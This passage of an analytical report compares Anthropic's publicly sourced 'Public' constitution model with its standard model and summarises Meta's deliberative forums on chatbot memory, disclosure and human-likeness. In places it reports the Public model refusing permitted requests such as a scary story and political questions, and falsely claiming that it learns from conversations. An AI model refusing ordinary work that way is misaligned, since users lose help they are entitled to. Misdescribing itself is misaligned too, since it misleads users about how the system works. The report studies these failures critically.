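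The Public model, however, scored 2 to 3 points lower than the Standard model for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Anthropic believes this is because the Public model declined to answer more often, usually explaining that it preferred not to give subjective opinions. The uniform drop fits this explanation. Most people who take a survey answer the questions, so declining moves the model away from every group, whereas a shift to the left or right would have moved it closer to some groups and further from others.

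Participants voted for a chatbot that is impartial and sticks to facts. Such a chatbot should be worse at imitating their opinions on gun control, so it is odd to count this as a failure of representation. But participants also voted for information that reflects all sides, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss gun control doesn't provide it. OpinionQA can't distinguish a model that sets out both sides from one that avoids the subject.

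Anthropic later developed a better test for this purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test scores how well a chatbot engages with opposing perspectives and tracks how often it refuses to answer. Two Claude models scored 95% for even-handedness, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Those Claude models were much newer than the ones in the experiment, so their scores can't be used to judge the Public constitution. Running the same test on the Public and Standard models would show whether the principle about all sides had any effect.

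### Human ratings

For the last set of scores, Anthropic hired people in the United States through Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters. Each rater talked to two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. The raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Anthropic converted the results into Elo scores, a system from chess that expresses win rates as points. If one model scores *D* points more than another, raters should prefer it with probability:

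P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The 2-point gap on helpfulness means that raters would choose the Standard model 50.3% of the time, or about half. The 22-point gap on harm means a win rate of about 53%.

It is unclear which model that second result favours. The table in Anthropic's paper labels the measure "harmfulness", which would make the higher-scoring Standard model more harmful. The text calls it "harmlessness", which would make the Standard model safer, but then interprets the score to mean that people found that model slightly more *helpful*, which is a different measure. Harmlessness is the most likely reading because the paper uses that word for this test nearly everywhere else. If so, raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's own constitution for harmlessness, the quality that constitution was written to improve.

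Anthropic's accounts also disagree on whether the gap is real. Its announcement reports no significant differences in the ratings, while the paper calls the gap "only just statistically significant". The number of comparisons favours the announcement's view, because if two models were equally good, one or the other would still win at least 53% of 500 comparisons nearly one time in five. The scores also draw on each model's results against Claude Instant 1.2, which makes them somewhat more precise, but a gap of this size is borderline at best. Anthropic's policy memo says that people found the two models "equally helpful and harmless", which is a fair summary of the ratings but leaves out the OpinionQA result.

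### How the replies differed

The benchmarks give little sense of what talking to the two models was like, so Anthropic also compared their replies to the same prompts. Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts they thought would make the models respond differently, and the published examples are ones that did. The examples illustrate what the constitutions may have changed, but they don't show how often such differences occurred.

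When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model said it was not, cited overwhelming evidence for six Apollo landings and attributed conspiracy theories to misinterpreted and selective evidence. The Standard model said it had no view on such controversial claims. When asked whether murder should be legal, the Public model declined to recommend it because "all human life is valuable". The Standard model refused to make suggestions about harmful acts and proposed a more positive conversation. Both replies were safe, but only the Public model gave a reason. Similarly, when asked about banning dogfights to the death, the Public model agreed with a ban, while the Standard model said it was not "comfortable" giving advice.

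Some of the public's principles made the model worse. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one, but the Public model refused, presumably because of the principle favouring the "least scary" response. The participants who supported that principle were probably thinking of a chatbot that frightens people unprompted, and few would have wanted to ban ghost stories. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with the data it was exposed to. The Standard model correctly explained that it did not learn from its experiences. The principle favouring signs of learning and improvement seems to have encouraged the Public model's misleading answer, despite several public principles on honesty.

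One of Anthropic's examples is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers asked each model whether it agreed with the public principle against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. The Standard model replied that it did not have principles in that sense. The paper reports that the Public model agreed, and quotes its opening words in favour of accuracy. But the full reply then argues that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence "could limit transparency and meaningful exchange". That comes close to rejecting the principle, and even clear agreement with a rule is poor evidence that a model follows it.

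### Why impartiality had two effects

The Public model answered more questions about disputed facts than the Standard model did, and fewer about political opinions. Anthropic thinks the public principles' emphasis on objectivity explains both differences. One principle favours the response that "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion". When the question is whether the moon landing happened, a response that sets out the evidence fits this principle better than a refusal does. No fact settles whether taxes are too high, so a response that declines to take a side will often fit the principle better than one that takes a side.

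The Standard constitution could also have contributed. One of its principles discourages responses implying that the model has opinions, and the Standard model's reply about the moon reads as if it had applied this rule to a question of fact. This can't be the full explanation, because the same rule should have made the Standard model decline political questions too, and it declined fewer of them than the Public model did. Anthropic proposed its explanation after seeing the results, and could have tested it by training a third model with the objectivity principles removed.

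The Public model did not separate facts from opinions cleanly either. Its replies depended on how contested a question was as well as on whether facts could settle it. Asked about climate change, it disclaimed any judgement, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that climate change is real and caused by humans. The Standard model gave only the disclaimer. The Public model's answer was more useful, but more cautious than its answer about the moon landing. The Public model was also willing to take a position on a policy when nearly everyone agrees, as its reply on dogfighting shows.

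### Whether a model follows its constitution

Anthropic defines alignment with public input as behaviour consistent with the public's preferences, and concedes that it had no direct measure of this. None of its tests checked the model's responses against each of the 75 principles. The raters came from another company's workforce and chose the responses they preferred, without checking them against the public's list. Anthropic could also have asked some of the original 1,002 participants whether the Public model behaved as they had intended. A test of the principles alone would miss a case like the scary story, where the model followed a rule too literally.

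Researchers have since built tests of this kind, mostly for constitutions written by developers. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model on Anthropic's 58 principles, using 11,230 conversations about potentially harmful subjects. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 300 further prompts. For each principle, another model judged which response fitted it better. A win rate of 50% for the fine-tuned model would mean that the training had made no difference.

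The average win rate across all the principles was 45.5%, so by this measure, training on the constitution made the model slightly worse at following it. On individual principles, the trained model won 62.7% of comparisons on avoiding threats and aggression and 62.0% on not posing as a medical authority, but only 28.7% on recognising universal equality and 25.7% on being friendly. Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models learn prohibitions more easily than positive, abstract aims, although the lowest win rate (23.3%) was for a principle they had classed as negative.

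This matters for the Public constitution because most of its principles describe something a response should do. Kyrychenko and colleagues also found that such positive principles are better guides to what people like. When a model used a positive principle to choose between two responses, the odds that it picked the one people had preferred were 27% higher than with a negative principle. That would raise a 55% chance of agreement to about 61%. The public's mostly positive principles may therefore describe a good chatbot better but be harder to train into a model.

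The training prompts are another possible explanation. Like Anthropic, Kyrychenko and colleagues trained on conversations about harm, which give a model few chances to learn friendliness. Their judge was also a small model that may have misapplied abstract principles, and their training method was simpler than Anthropic's. The study is therefore a reason not to assume that models follow their constitutions, but it doesn't show that the Public model failed to follow its own. It supports Anthropic's finding on capabilities, since the models scored about the same on MMLU (66%) with or without training on the principles.

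The study could have provided a more direct test, because it had collected the Public constitution. It set that constitution aside because researchers had modified the participants' wording, and kept only the 20 statements that participants agreed with most and the 20 they rejected most. It used those statements to compare principles and did not train a model on them.

Larger commercial models follow their written principles more closely. *SpecEval* (2025) audited models against their own developers' published rules, automatically turning each rule into test prompts and using language models to judge the responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Claude's Constitution, the source of the Standard constitution, and Anthropic's models followed their rules more closely than other developers' models did. This is some evidence that a written constitution can describe a model's behaviour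 fairly well. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a newer model whose training went well beyond one round of constitutional training, and no comparable score exists for the Public model.

A score like this is also less meaningful when the rules are vague. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) studied twelve leading models and let its judge label a response "ambiguous", rather than guess, when OpenAI's published rules did not settle whether it was acceptable. The public principle that favours the response with "the most good qualities" is so vague that a judge applying it would often need that label.

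*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers a way to check for this problem before training. Its test, ConstitutionEval, consists of questions whose answers the constitution is supposed to determine. To find out whether it does, the researchers gave a strong model the constitution and 240 of the questions, and it got 98.3% right. Their own, much smaller models scored about 67%, so the lower score was due to the models rather than the questions. The same procedure would work on the Public constitution. If a strong model given the 75 principles could not tell which response fits them better, the principles would be at fault, and better training could not fix that.

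Anthropic went through its process once, from votes to principles to a finished model. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a repeating cycle for publicly funded national models, in which the organisers draft a constitution with public participation, test it, collect criticism and revise it. The proposal has no results to compare with Anthropic's, but the cycle would let participants see the effects of their rules. Someone who had voted for the "least scary" response could read the refusal to tell a ghost story and suggest a narrower rule, such as not frightening people who haven't asked for it.

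## What participants in Meta's forums chose

Participants in the October 2023 forum were willing to let a chatbot remember their conversations and behave much like a person, as long as users knew about it. Support was 33 to 50 percentage points lower, depending on the country, for proposals in which users would not know.

Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10. Chang and colleagues group these ratings into opposed, in the middle and in favour, and report them separately for Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The figures below list the countries in that order and come from the survey after the event, except where they show a change of opinion.

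### Knowing that it is a bot

Over 90% of participants in every country wanted a chatbot to tell users at least once that it is a bot. They disagreed about how often, and no answer won a majority in any country. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer before and after deliberating.

| When the chatbot should tell users | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
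| With every response | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Periodically, such as every few questions | 19 → 22 | 27 → 35 | 29 → 43 | 27 → 37 |
| When they first register | 37 → 43 | 47 → 49 | 39 → 45 | 30 → 39 |
| Never | 12 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 6 → 3 |

Constant reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot lost much of their support outside Brazil. Americans had liked them best before the event. Chang and colleagues left the participants' arguments for later reports, but people may have expected the repetition to be annoying.

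A single notice at sign-up was the most popular answer in all four countries, but 56% of Americans wanted reminders at least every few questions. Americans who wanted a reminder with every response would presumably have preferred periodic reminders to a single notice, so periodic reminders would probably have won a US vote between those two options. The other three countries were split almost evenly between people who wanted repeated reminders and people who wanted a single notice or none.

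### Memory and personal data

The forum asked participants about similar proposals with and without a condition attached, so the results show how much each condition changed support. The table shows the percentage in favour.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not told | 30.2 | 24.7 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| Use past conversations if the user is told | 77.6 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 74.5 |
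| Use them if the user is told and can see and delete the history | 83.4 | 81.4 | 87.8 | 78.0 |
| Use online activity to personalise responses | 65.0 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
| Use online activity with the user's permission | 83.2 | 58.4 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Prioritise standard responses that use no personal data | 61.2 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 64.6 |

Support for chatbot memory rose by 40 to 50 points when the user would be told about it, and by only 3 to 7 more when the user could also delete the history. The proposals didn't specify what counts as telling the user. A message at the start of each conversation would meet the condition, but so would a sentence in a privacy policy, which few people read. The disclosure question let participants say how often a chatbot should identify itself, but no proposal let them say how plainly it should explain what it remembers.

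German participants were much warier of chatbots using people's online activity than their past conversations. A quarter opposed the use of online activity even with the user's permission. People choose to have conversations with a chatbot, but their online activity could include anything they have looked at elsewhere.

Majorities everywhere also wanted chatbots to prioritise standard responses that use no personal data, which seems to contradict their support for personalisation. Chang and colleagues reconcile the two by concluding that people wanted personalisation to be opt-in. This is a sensible reading, although participants did not see a proposal worded that way.

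### Human-likeness and emotional support

Participants were divided on whether chatbots should be human-like, with support ranging from 39.6% to 53.7% across the four countries. They agreed more when a proposal specified whether users would be told they were talking to a chatbot. Between 64% (Brazil) and 79% (Germany) opposed making chatbots as human-like as possible if users were not told, while majorities of 51.7% to 63.4% were in favour if users were told.

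The biggest change on the general question came in Spain, where support rose from 37.7% to 53.7%. Chang and colleagues write that 16% of Spanish participants changed their minds, but 16 points is the net change in support. The share opposed fell by 7.9 points, the share who did not know by 5.7 and the share in the middle by 2.4, so about half of the gain came from people who had not opposed the idea. In Germany, the average rating fell from 5.20 to 4.77. Participants in both countries had the same kind of briefing and the same format, so the event did not push everyone towards human-like chatbots.

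Two further proposals concerned emotional support, and both specified that users would know. The first would let a chatbot use a person's emotional cues to direct the conversation, and 68.0%, 76.3%, 69.2% and 61.3% supported it. The second would let it use "conversational tactics" to get people to express their deepest thoughts and feelings, and 71.2%, 56.2%, 66.3% and 56.4% supported it. The 20-point drop in Germany suggests that many Germans saw a difference between responding to people's emotions and trying to draw them out.

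The stated purpose in both proposals was to offer "the greatest potential support". A company might also use such tactics to keep people talking longer, and participants would probably have been less supportive of a proposal that mentioned this.

### Offensive and unpredictable chatbots

Most participants (65.5% to 73.3%) wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. They were more divided about exceptions. Between 33.3% and 40.7% would allow a chatbot designed as an assistant to give responses that some people might find offensive, and between 44.8% and 52.7% would allow this for a character that entertains or tells jokes.

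Warning users did less to win support for offensive responses than for chatbot memory. A proposal to let all chatbots give potentially offensive responses if users know about it won 50.8% support in Spain and 50.7% in the United States, but less than half in Brazil and Germany. This makes sense, because people who are told about data collection can refuse it, while a warning about offensive responses doesn't stop users from receiving them.

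Opinions sometimes differed widely within a country. German men were about 20 points more willing than German women to allow offensive responses, and the discussions barely narrowed the gap. Any single setting for all German users would therefore displease a large group. About 70% to 75% of participants in every country supported a proposal that avoids this problem by letting users control how predictable their chatbot is.

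Participants also wanted different behaviour from different products. About three-quarters in every country said that informational chatbots should prioritise consistent and predictable responses. For entertainment chatbots, 49.3%, 47.7%, 55.8% and 49.3% preferred unpredictable and edgy responses over inoffensive ones. A company with one general-purpose assistant would have to work out which kind of response a user wants at a given moment.

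### Sources and human rights

Several proposals were about whose perspectives a chatbot should present when a topic involves trade-offs, and others were about where it should get its information. The table again shows the percentage in favour.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspectives of the user's national organisations, whatever their human rights record | 43.7 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 38.7 |
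| The same, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 61.3 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 62.4 |
| International perspectives, even if they conflict with local or national ones | 62.4 | 62.7 | 55.1 | 54.8 |
| Perspectives of the country in which the chatbot was created | 77.4 | 51.4 | 47.9 | 57.7 |
| Information primarily from global authorities, such as the World Health Organization | 77 | 84 | 83 | 65 |
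| Information primarily from the user's national organisations | 69 | 51 | 61 | 59 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about whether an organisation respected human rights than whether it was local, national or international. This conclusion fits Germany best, where the human rights condition raised support for national perspectives by 40 points. In Brazil it raised support by 18 points, and 45.9% of Brazilian participants would accept local perspectives with no condition.

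Brazilian participants' favourite source of perspectives was the country where the chatbot was created, which for a Meta chatbot is the United States. It is more likely that many of them were thinking of a Brazilian chatbot, or of something other than nationality, than that they trusted American perspectives more than Americans did.

Some of these answers conflict. A chatbot cannot draw *primarily* on both the World Health Organization and national bodies, yet 83% of Spanish participants supported the first and 61% the second, so at least 44% must have supported both. The ratings do not determine which source a chatbot should follow when a national health ministry and the WHO give different advice.

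### Companionship and romance

Among the more contentious subjects, participants agreed most clearly about companionship. A large majority in each country (78.2%, 77.8%, 76.6% and 72.8%) wanted developers to train chatbots to offer friendly companionship and avoid romance. About 37% in each country would let informed users use chatbots however they like, "including romantic relationships", but more people opposed this than supported it.

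Another proposal would let people interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, *whether or not* they know what they are dealing with. It goes further than the proposal about romance, since romance with a chatbot is legal and no one has to be informed. Anyone who supports it ought to support the narrower one too. But it was much more popular:

| In favour, before → after deliberating | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
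|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use the informed user likes, including romance | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| Any legal use, informed or not | 65.3 → 63.7 | 50.1 → 47.3 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 41.8 |
| Gap | 27.7 → 26.0 | 24.4 → 10.1 | 20.1 → 10.3 | 9.2 → 5.2 |

People apparently support freedom in the abstract, but less so when someone names a use they dislike. After the discussions, the gap between these two levels of support shrank by 40% to 60% everywhere except Brazil. This is some of the better evidence in the report that deliberation worked as its advocates promise, because people's answers became more consistent with each other without everyone moving to the same side.

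Related proposals dealt with people who use a chatbot to help their relationships with others, for example by having it write messages to a date. Majorities everywhere opposed this if the other person does not know (52.3%, 64.1%, 67.2% and 55.0%) and supported it if the other person does (57.3%, 61.6%, 54.4% and 52.1%). Participants thus wanted openness towards people who aren't using the chatbot, as well as those who are.

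Age mattered most in the United States. Before the forum, Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to using AI for romance, for any legal purpose and for help with human relationships. The gaps narrowed somewhat afterwards.

### Which changes the forum caused

People may answer a survey differently the second time simply because they have thought about the questions. Subtracting the control group's change removes this effect as well as that of events in the news:

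difference in differences = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Take the proposal that chatbots should use past conversations even if users are not told. American participants lowered their average rating from 5.11 to 4.15. American controls lowered theirs from 5.14 to 4.77. The calculation is:

(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

Support fell among participants, but it also fell among people who did not attend, by more than a third as much. Attending the forum therefore seems to have lowered support by about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale.

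In Brazil, the same proposal produced the largest effect in the forum. Participants' ratings fell by 1.06 while the control group's rose slightly, a difference of −1.15. In Germany, participants' ratings fell by 0.91, but the control group's fell by 0.45 too, and the difference of −0.46 was not statistically significant.

Chang and colleagues made this calculation for 36 proposals in each of the four countries, 144 times in all. The difference was significant for seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. The total is 30, and chance alone would produce about seven. The forum changed some opinions, but in most cases it had no detectable effect.

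On the 25 proposals outside the questions about disclosure and sources, comparing participants before and after gives 38 significant changes, but only 19 remain significant after subtracting the change in the control group. For instance, opposition to secretly human-like chatbots grew significantly among participants in all four countries, but only the change in Brazil is still significant with the control group's change subtracted. Some of the other changes may also be real, because subtracting a second sample makes an estimate less precise.

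A few of the surviving 30 are weaker than they look:

- The largest German effect, +1.01 for relying primarily on national organisations, owes more to the controls than to the participants. The controls' rating fell by 0.53, so participants' own rating rose by only about 0.48.
- Germans also appear to have warmed to people secretly using chatbots in their relationships (+0.45). In fact participants became slightly less favourable, and the controls turned against the idea more sharply.
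- The significant Spanish and American results on disclosure come from an average that has no clear meaning. The published averages fit the percentages only if the analysts numbered the answers from 1 (with every response) to 4 (never) and counted "don't know" as 5.

The method also assumes that without the forum, participants would have changed as much as the controls did. This is reasonable where the two groups started out alike, but less so in Germany, where they differed on 13 proposals. German participants' support for romantic use rose from 3.77 to 4.31, while the controls' stayed close to 4.8. This is a significant effect of +0.60, but participants were still less favourable than the controls at the end. If their first answers were unusually low by chance, some of this rise would have happened without the forum.

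The forum's most dependable effect was on support for using past conversations. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, it significantly lowered support for using them without telling people and significantly raised support for using them when people know and can delete them. In Germany, support changed in the same directions, but not significantly. No proposal had a significant change in support in all four countries.

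The report gives no control-group figures for the general question about human-like chatbots, so the well-known shift among Spanish participants can be checked only indirectly. On the closest proposal, which adds the condition that users know they are talking to a chatbot, Spanish participants' ratings rose by 0.90 and the control group's by 0.20. The difference of 0.70 is significant, so deliberation probably accounts for most of the Spanish change.

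In Meta's own, less precise summary, Broxmeyer reports that the deliberations increased agreement with using past conversations as long as people know about it. The average rating of that proposal fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and Spain was the only country where it rose more than in the control group. The claim would have been accurate for the version that lets users delete their history, which gained support in every country.

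Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are also a result, because people kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. This is fair in principle, but participants had a few minutes for each proposal, so some opinions may have stayed the same because nobody in the group had time to challenge them.

### Knowledge and approval of AI

Deliberative Polling is meant to produce informed opinions, and participants did learn something. The survey had five factual questions, all answerable from the briefing. Scores rose on every question in Germany, Spain and the United States and on four of the five in Brazil. The largest gain was in Germany, where the share who knew that a chatbot hallucinates when it presents false statements as true rose from 39.5% to 60.0%.

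That gain of 20.5 points probably explains Broxmeyer's statement in Meta's summary that participants' *perspectives* changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. The largest shift on a policy proposal in Stanford's tables was 16.1 points, in American opposition to using past conversations without telling people.

Even after the event, many participants lacked basic knowledge about chatbots. Only 36.5% of Brazilians and 37.3% of Americans could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and 21.2% of Spanish participants knew what kind of data developers use to train language models. Participants often judged whether a chatbot should use someone's data without being sure how chatbots use data. They did not need technical details to say that users should know about this use, but those details mattered more for questions such as which sources a chatbot should draw on.

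The share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact also rose, from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil, 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States. Chang and colleagues say that a majority in each country held this view, but in the United States this was true only after the event.

Even without a slanted briefing, a company-sponsored event could produce this rise, because people who have enjoyed a weekend as a company's guests may feel more kindly towards its products. Nothing in the report shows how much this mattered. A general improvement in the public mood during October 2023 could also be responsible, since the report gives control-group figures for the proposals but not for approval of AI. The controls answered surveys at the same times, so publishing their answers to this question, if they were asked it, would show whether the public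 mood had improved.

However, participants became more hostile to chatbots that use past conversations without telling people. Goodwill towards Meta does not explain this well, because a company whose business depends on personal data might want that practice. Meta could still have influenced the results through the choice of options. Someone who leaves the forum convinced that a chatbot may remember everything *if it tells people* has taken a firm position on consent, but has also approved a product that relies on memory.

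### Five more countries in 2024

The October 2024 forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey dealt with AI agents, which Chang and colleagues describe in their 2025 report as AI that performs actions on a person's behalf. Its 19 proposals, half as many as the year before, covered how agents should personalise what they do and interact with people.

The answers largely repeated the earlier preference for openness. According to CDDRL, participants were less comfortable with autonomous agents that do not make clear what they are doing. They preferred actively choosing what an agent remembers to having memory on by default or being asked only once. They wanted people to learn about AI before using it and agents to ask clarifying questions before producing something. As in 2023, participants found it more acceptable for AI to help with someone's relationships if the other person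 knows.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab adds that participants favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists the findings on memory and regional tailoring but leaves out the one on human-like agents. It presents the results as support for "a vision for personalized AI". This summary is generous, because participants supported personalisation but also kept asking for controls.

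*Comparing African Voices on AI*, a conference abstract by Tsoi, gives some national figures from deliberations in Nigeria and South Africa. It doesn't name Meta's forum, but its countries and proposals match the forum's. After deliberating, 82.8% of Nigerians and 58.1% of South Africans thought agents should remember past behaviour or preferences by default. Among Nigerians, 90.9% supported letting users choose what the agent remembers, 92% agreed that agents working on their own would save people time, and 88.5% supported agents that respond to emotional cues if the user knows. South Africans were more cautious on all of these points.

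In Nigeria, then, participants preferred active choice, but both options were popular. Most participants in both countries would have supported a company's decision to switch memory on by default, even though they liked active choice better.

Participants in the 2023 and 2024 forums differed more in how enthusiastic they were than in what they wanted. Those in all nine countries preferred openness and user control. The 2023 proposal closest to the 2024 one on default memory was to use past conversations when the user is told, which 74% to 84% supported. Support for default memory was within that range in Nigeria and well below it in South Africa. The comparison is rough because memory by default may not involve telling the user.

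Brazilians had the most favourable view of AI in 2023, and 65.0% of them would let chatbots use people's online activity even when the proposal did not mention permission, twice the German share. On this question Brazil was closer to Nigeria, while South Africa's caution was closer to Germany's. The difference is therefore not simply between richer and poorer countries either.

Other findings changed between the forums. In 2023, deliberation made participants more likely to think that people will feel less lonely with AI, by 10.6 points in Spain. In 2024, it made participants less likely to think so. Men and women differed by up to 20 points on some proposals in Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023, but in 2024 CDDRL found no consistent or significant effect of gender.

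These contrasts could have causes other than nationality. A year had passed, the subject had moved from chatbots to agents, and the questions were new. The samples were also small. With about 177 people per country, even a perfectly random sample has a margin of error of around 7 points either way, so the 25-point gap between Nigeria and South Africa is probably real but smaller ones may not be. A better comparison would ask people in both sets of countries the same questions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* made a start in November 2025, when Meta and companies including Microsoft and PayPal consulted people in India and the United States at the same event.

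### American choices in the forum and on Polis

Americans took part in both the 2023 forum and Anthropic's exercise on Polis, which ran within weeks of each other. Four subjects came up in both, and the two groups broadly agreed on each, but the forum's questions were more detailed.

| Subject | Public constitution, from Polis | American participants in Meta's forum |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about being an AI | The AI should identify itself as an AI | 95% wanted it to say so at least once, and 56% wanted repeated reminders |
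| Impartial sources | Be unbiased, keep to facts and reflect all sides | 65% supported relying mainly on global authorities, 59% on national organisations |
| Offensiveness | Be polite and respectful, but talk "without filter" | 67% wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default, and 53% would let a comic character offend |
| Friendliness | Be kind | 73% wanted friendly companionship but no romance |

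Polis participants and Meta's forum participants agreed most that an AI should be honest about being an AI. Polis participants adopted this as a rule, and only 3% of Americans in the forum thought it unnecessary. When the forum also asked how often an AI should disclose this, participants were no longer nearly unanimous.

The two exercises asked about different aspects of impartiality. The Public constitution does not say which sources a chatbot should use to reflect all sides of an issue. Forum participants had to consider whether it should use a scientific journal, the WHO or an American organisation. Americans rated the WHO and similar bodies lower than participants in any other country did, which suggests that many of them would not regard a response based on such sources as neutral.

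Both groups were divided about offence. On Polis, an uncensored chatbot was one of the most divisive ideas. In the forum, a narrow majority of Americans favoured letting chatbots give potentially offensive responses if users know about it (50.7% to 32.2%). The forum could also record that people expect different manners from an assistant than from a character who tells jokes. The Public constitution, by contrast, calls for good manners "in every scenario", with no exception for a user who asks for a rude joke.

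The forum's results look much less like a consensus. Among Americans in Meta's forum, the most popular proposal, on memory that users can inspect and delete, had 78.0% support, so no proposal would have met the cutoff of roughly 85% in each opinion group that Anthropic applied on Polis. Part of the gap comes from the rating scale, which let people choose a middle option. Excluding people in the middle or undecided, support for the same proposal was about 90%. Most of the others would still have missed the cutoff by that measure, including every proposal about offence that went beyond the default.

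The most likely reason is that Meta's proposals were more specific. Nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be kind, but it is harder to decide whether that includes drawing out a lonely person's deepest feelings. When Meta asked Americans, 56% said yes and 27% said no.

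## What Anthropic and Meta did with the results

Anthropic added one principle from its public input process to the constitution of Claude 3, the model family it released in March 2024. In 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a long document written by its own staff. Meta says its 2023 forum guided several decisions about chatbots, including some about user notifications, but it doesn't say which notifications. The only tool it names is for virtual reality, and it links that tool to an earlier forum. Meta's conduct on romance and personal data sometimes went against what forum participants said they wanted.

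### One principle in Claude 3

Anthropic does not appear to have offered the Public model to customers. It had trained the model for the experiment, at the size of Claude Instant. The Collective Intelligence Project called the work a pilot and hoped that such processes would one day feed into the large general-purpose models behind commercial products. Five months later, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* said that most of the principles in Claude's constitution were the same as those published in May 2023, so Claude 3 learned from an amended version of the staff's list.

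The document names one amendment, in which Anthropic added a principle telling Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. One passage says the company "sourced" this principle from Collective Constitutional AI, and another says the public input process "informed" it. Both passages paraphrase the principle, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic kept the participants' wording.

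The principle on disability is the best-documented case of influence in either programme. It was on the participants' list but missing from Anthropic's, and within months the company added one to its own list and named the source. But the change was small. If Claude 3's list had 59 principles and training used them equally often, the new one would have guided about 1.7% of the comparisons.

Anthropic also says that the addition resulted in "lower model stereotype bias". The 2023 experiment could not support that claim, because the constitutions of the Public and Standard models differed in more than one principle. Showing the effect for Claude 3 would require comparing versions of the model trained with and without the principle, and Anthropic reports no such comparison in the passage where it makes the claim.

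Anthropic did not explain why it chose this principle out of 75. It may have been the easiest to accept, since it filled an obvious gap and conflicted with little else on the list. Disability was also one of the two categories in which the Public model's bias score improved most. Adopting the principles on objectivity, which distinguished the public's list more clearly, would have been a bigger change because they affect how Claude talks about politics.

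Other things besides the constitution also influenced Claude's behaviour. Contract workers chose between model outputs, and Anthropic used some of those choices in training. A separate use policy banned political campaigning with Claude and required businesses to disclose in certain cases that they were using AI. The participants had also wanted an AI that identifies itself, but Anthropic does not attribute the disclosure rule to their votes.

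### Who wrote the 2026 constitution

Anthropic published a very different constitution on 21 January 2026. Staff had previously called it the "soul" document, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). It is mostly explanation, written primarily for Claude and secondarily for human readers.

*Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic dropped the list because it had come to believe that a model needs to understand why its developers want it to behave in a certain way. A bare rule can go wrong in situations that nobody foresaw. In Anthropic's example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics might learn to care more about following rules than about helping people. The Public model's refusal to write a ghost story, apparently because of the principle on the "least scary" response, looks like the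 same kind of failure, although Anthropic does not cite it.

According to the acknowledgements, Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Several Claude models commented on drafts and wrote some first-draft text. Anthropic also thanks 17 outsiders by name for detailed comments. They include the philosopher Will MacAskill, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Paul Tighe, a Catholic bishop who works at the Vatican. Others research AI risk. Axios reports that the team also worked with outside experts in areas where AI poses higher risks.

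Neither the acknowledgements nor the announcement mentions a poll, a vote or any other consultation of the general public. The employees thanked for feedback include three of the researchers who ran the earlier experiment, Deep Ganguli, Esin Durmus and Alex Tamkin. They could have passed on what they learned from the public's votes, but nothing in the published account shows that they did.

Anthropic expects to keep seeking feedback on future versions of the constitution from experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields. It also hopes an outside community will form to criticise such documents. Its plans for consulting Claude are more definite, and according to the constitution, the company already collects feedback from current models and wants to develop "more formal mechanisms" for learning Claude's views. The constitution includes no similar commitment to survey people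 who use Claude or are affected by it.

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues took up the invitation to criticise in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, written for the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on the safety of online platforms. They object to describing an AI system as something close to a person, and recommend tying the document's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic named the Declaration as a source of eight principles in its 2023 list, so they are asking it to return to a source it used before.

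The new format also makes the 2023 method hard to repeat. Polis participants could vote on a principle because it fitted into 140 characters and made sense alone. The 2026 constitution has more than 20,000 words, and its parts depend on one another. Anthropic says it wrote the document for precision rather than accessibility. The public could still give views on particular conflicts, such as when Claude should put a user's safety above her wishes, but Anthropic staff would have to decide how to apply those views to the text.

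### Whether the public's themes appear

Anthropic's 2026 constitution includes several things that participants wanted in 2023, and on one subject the company moved from its earlier rules towards the public's list.

| Subject | Participants in 2023 | Constitution of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Several principles on truth and accuracy | High standards of honesty as part of Claude's ethics |
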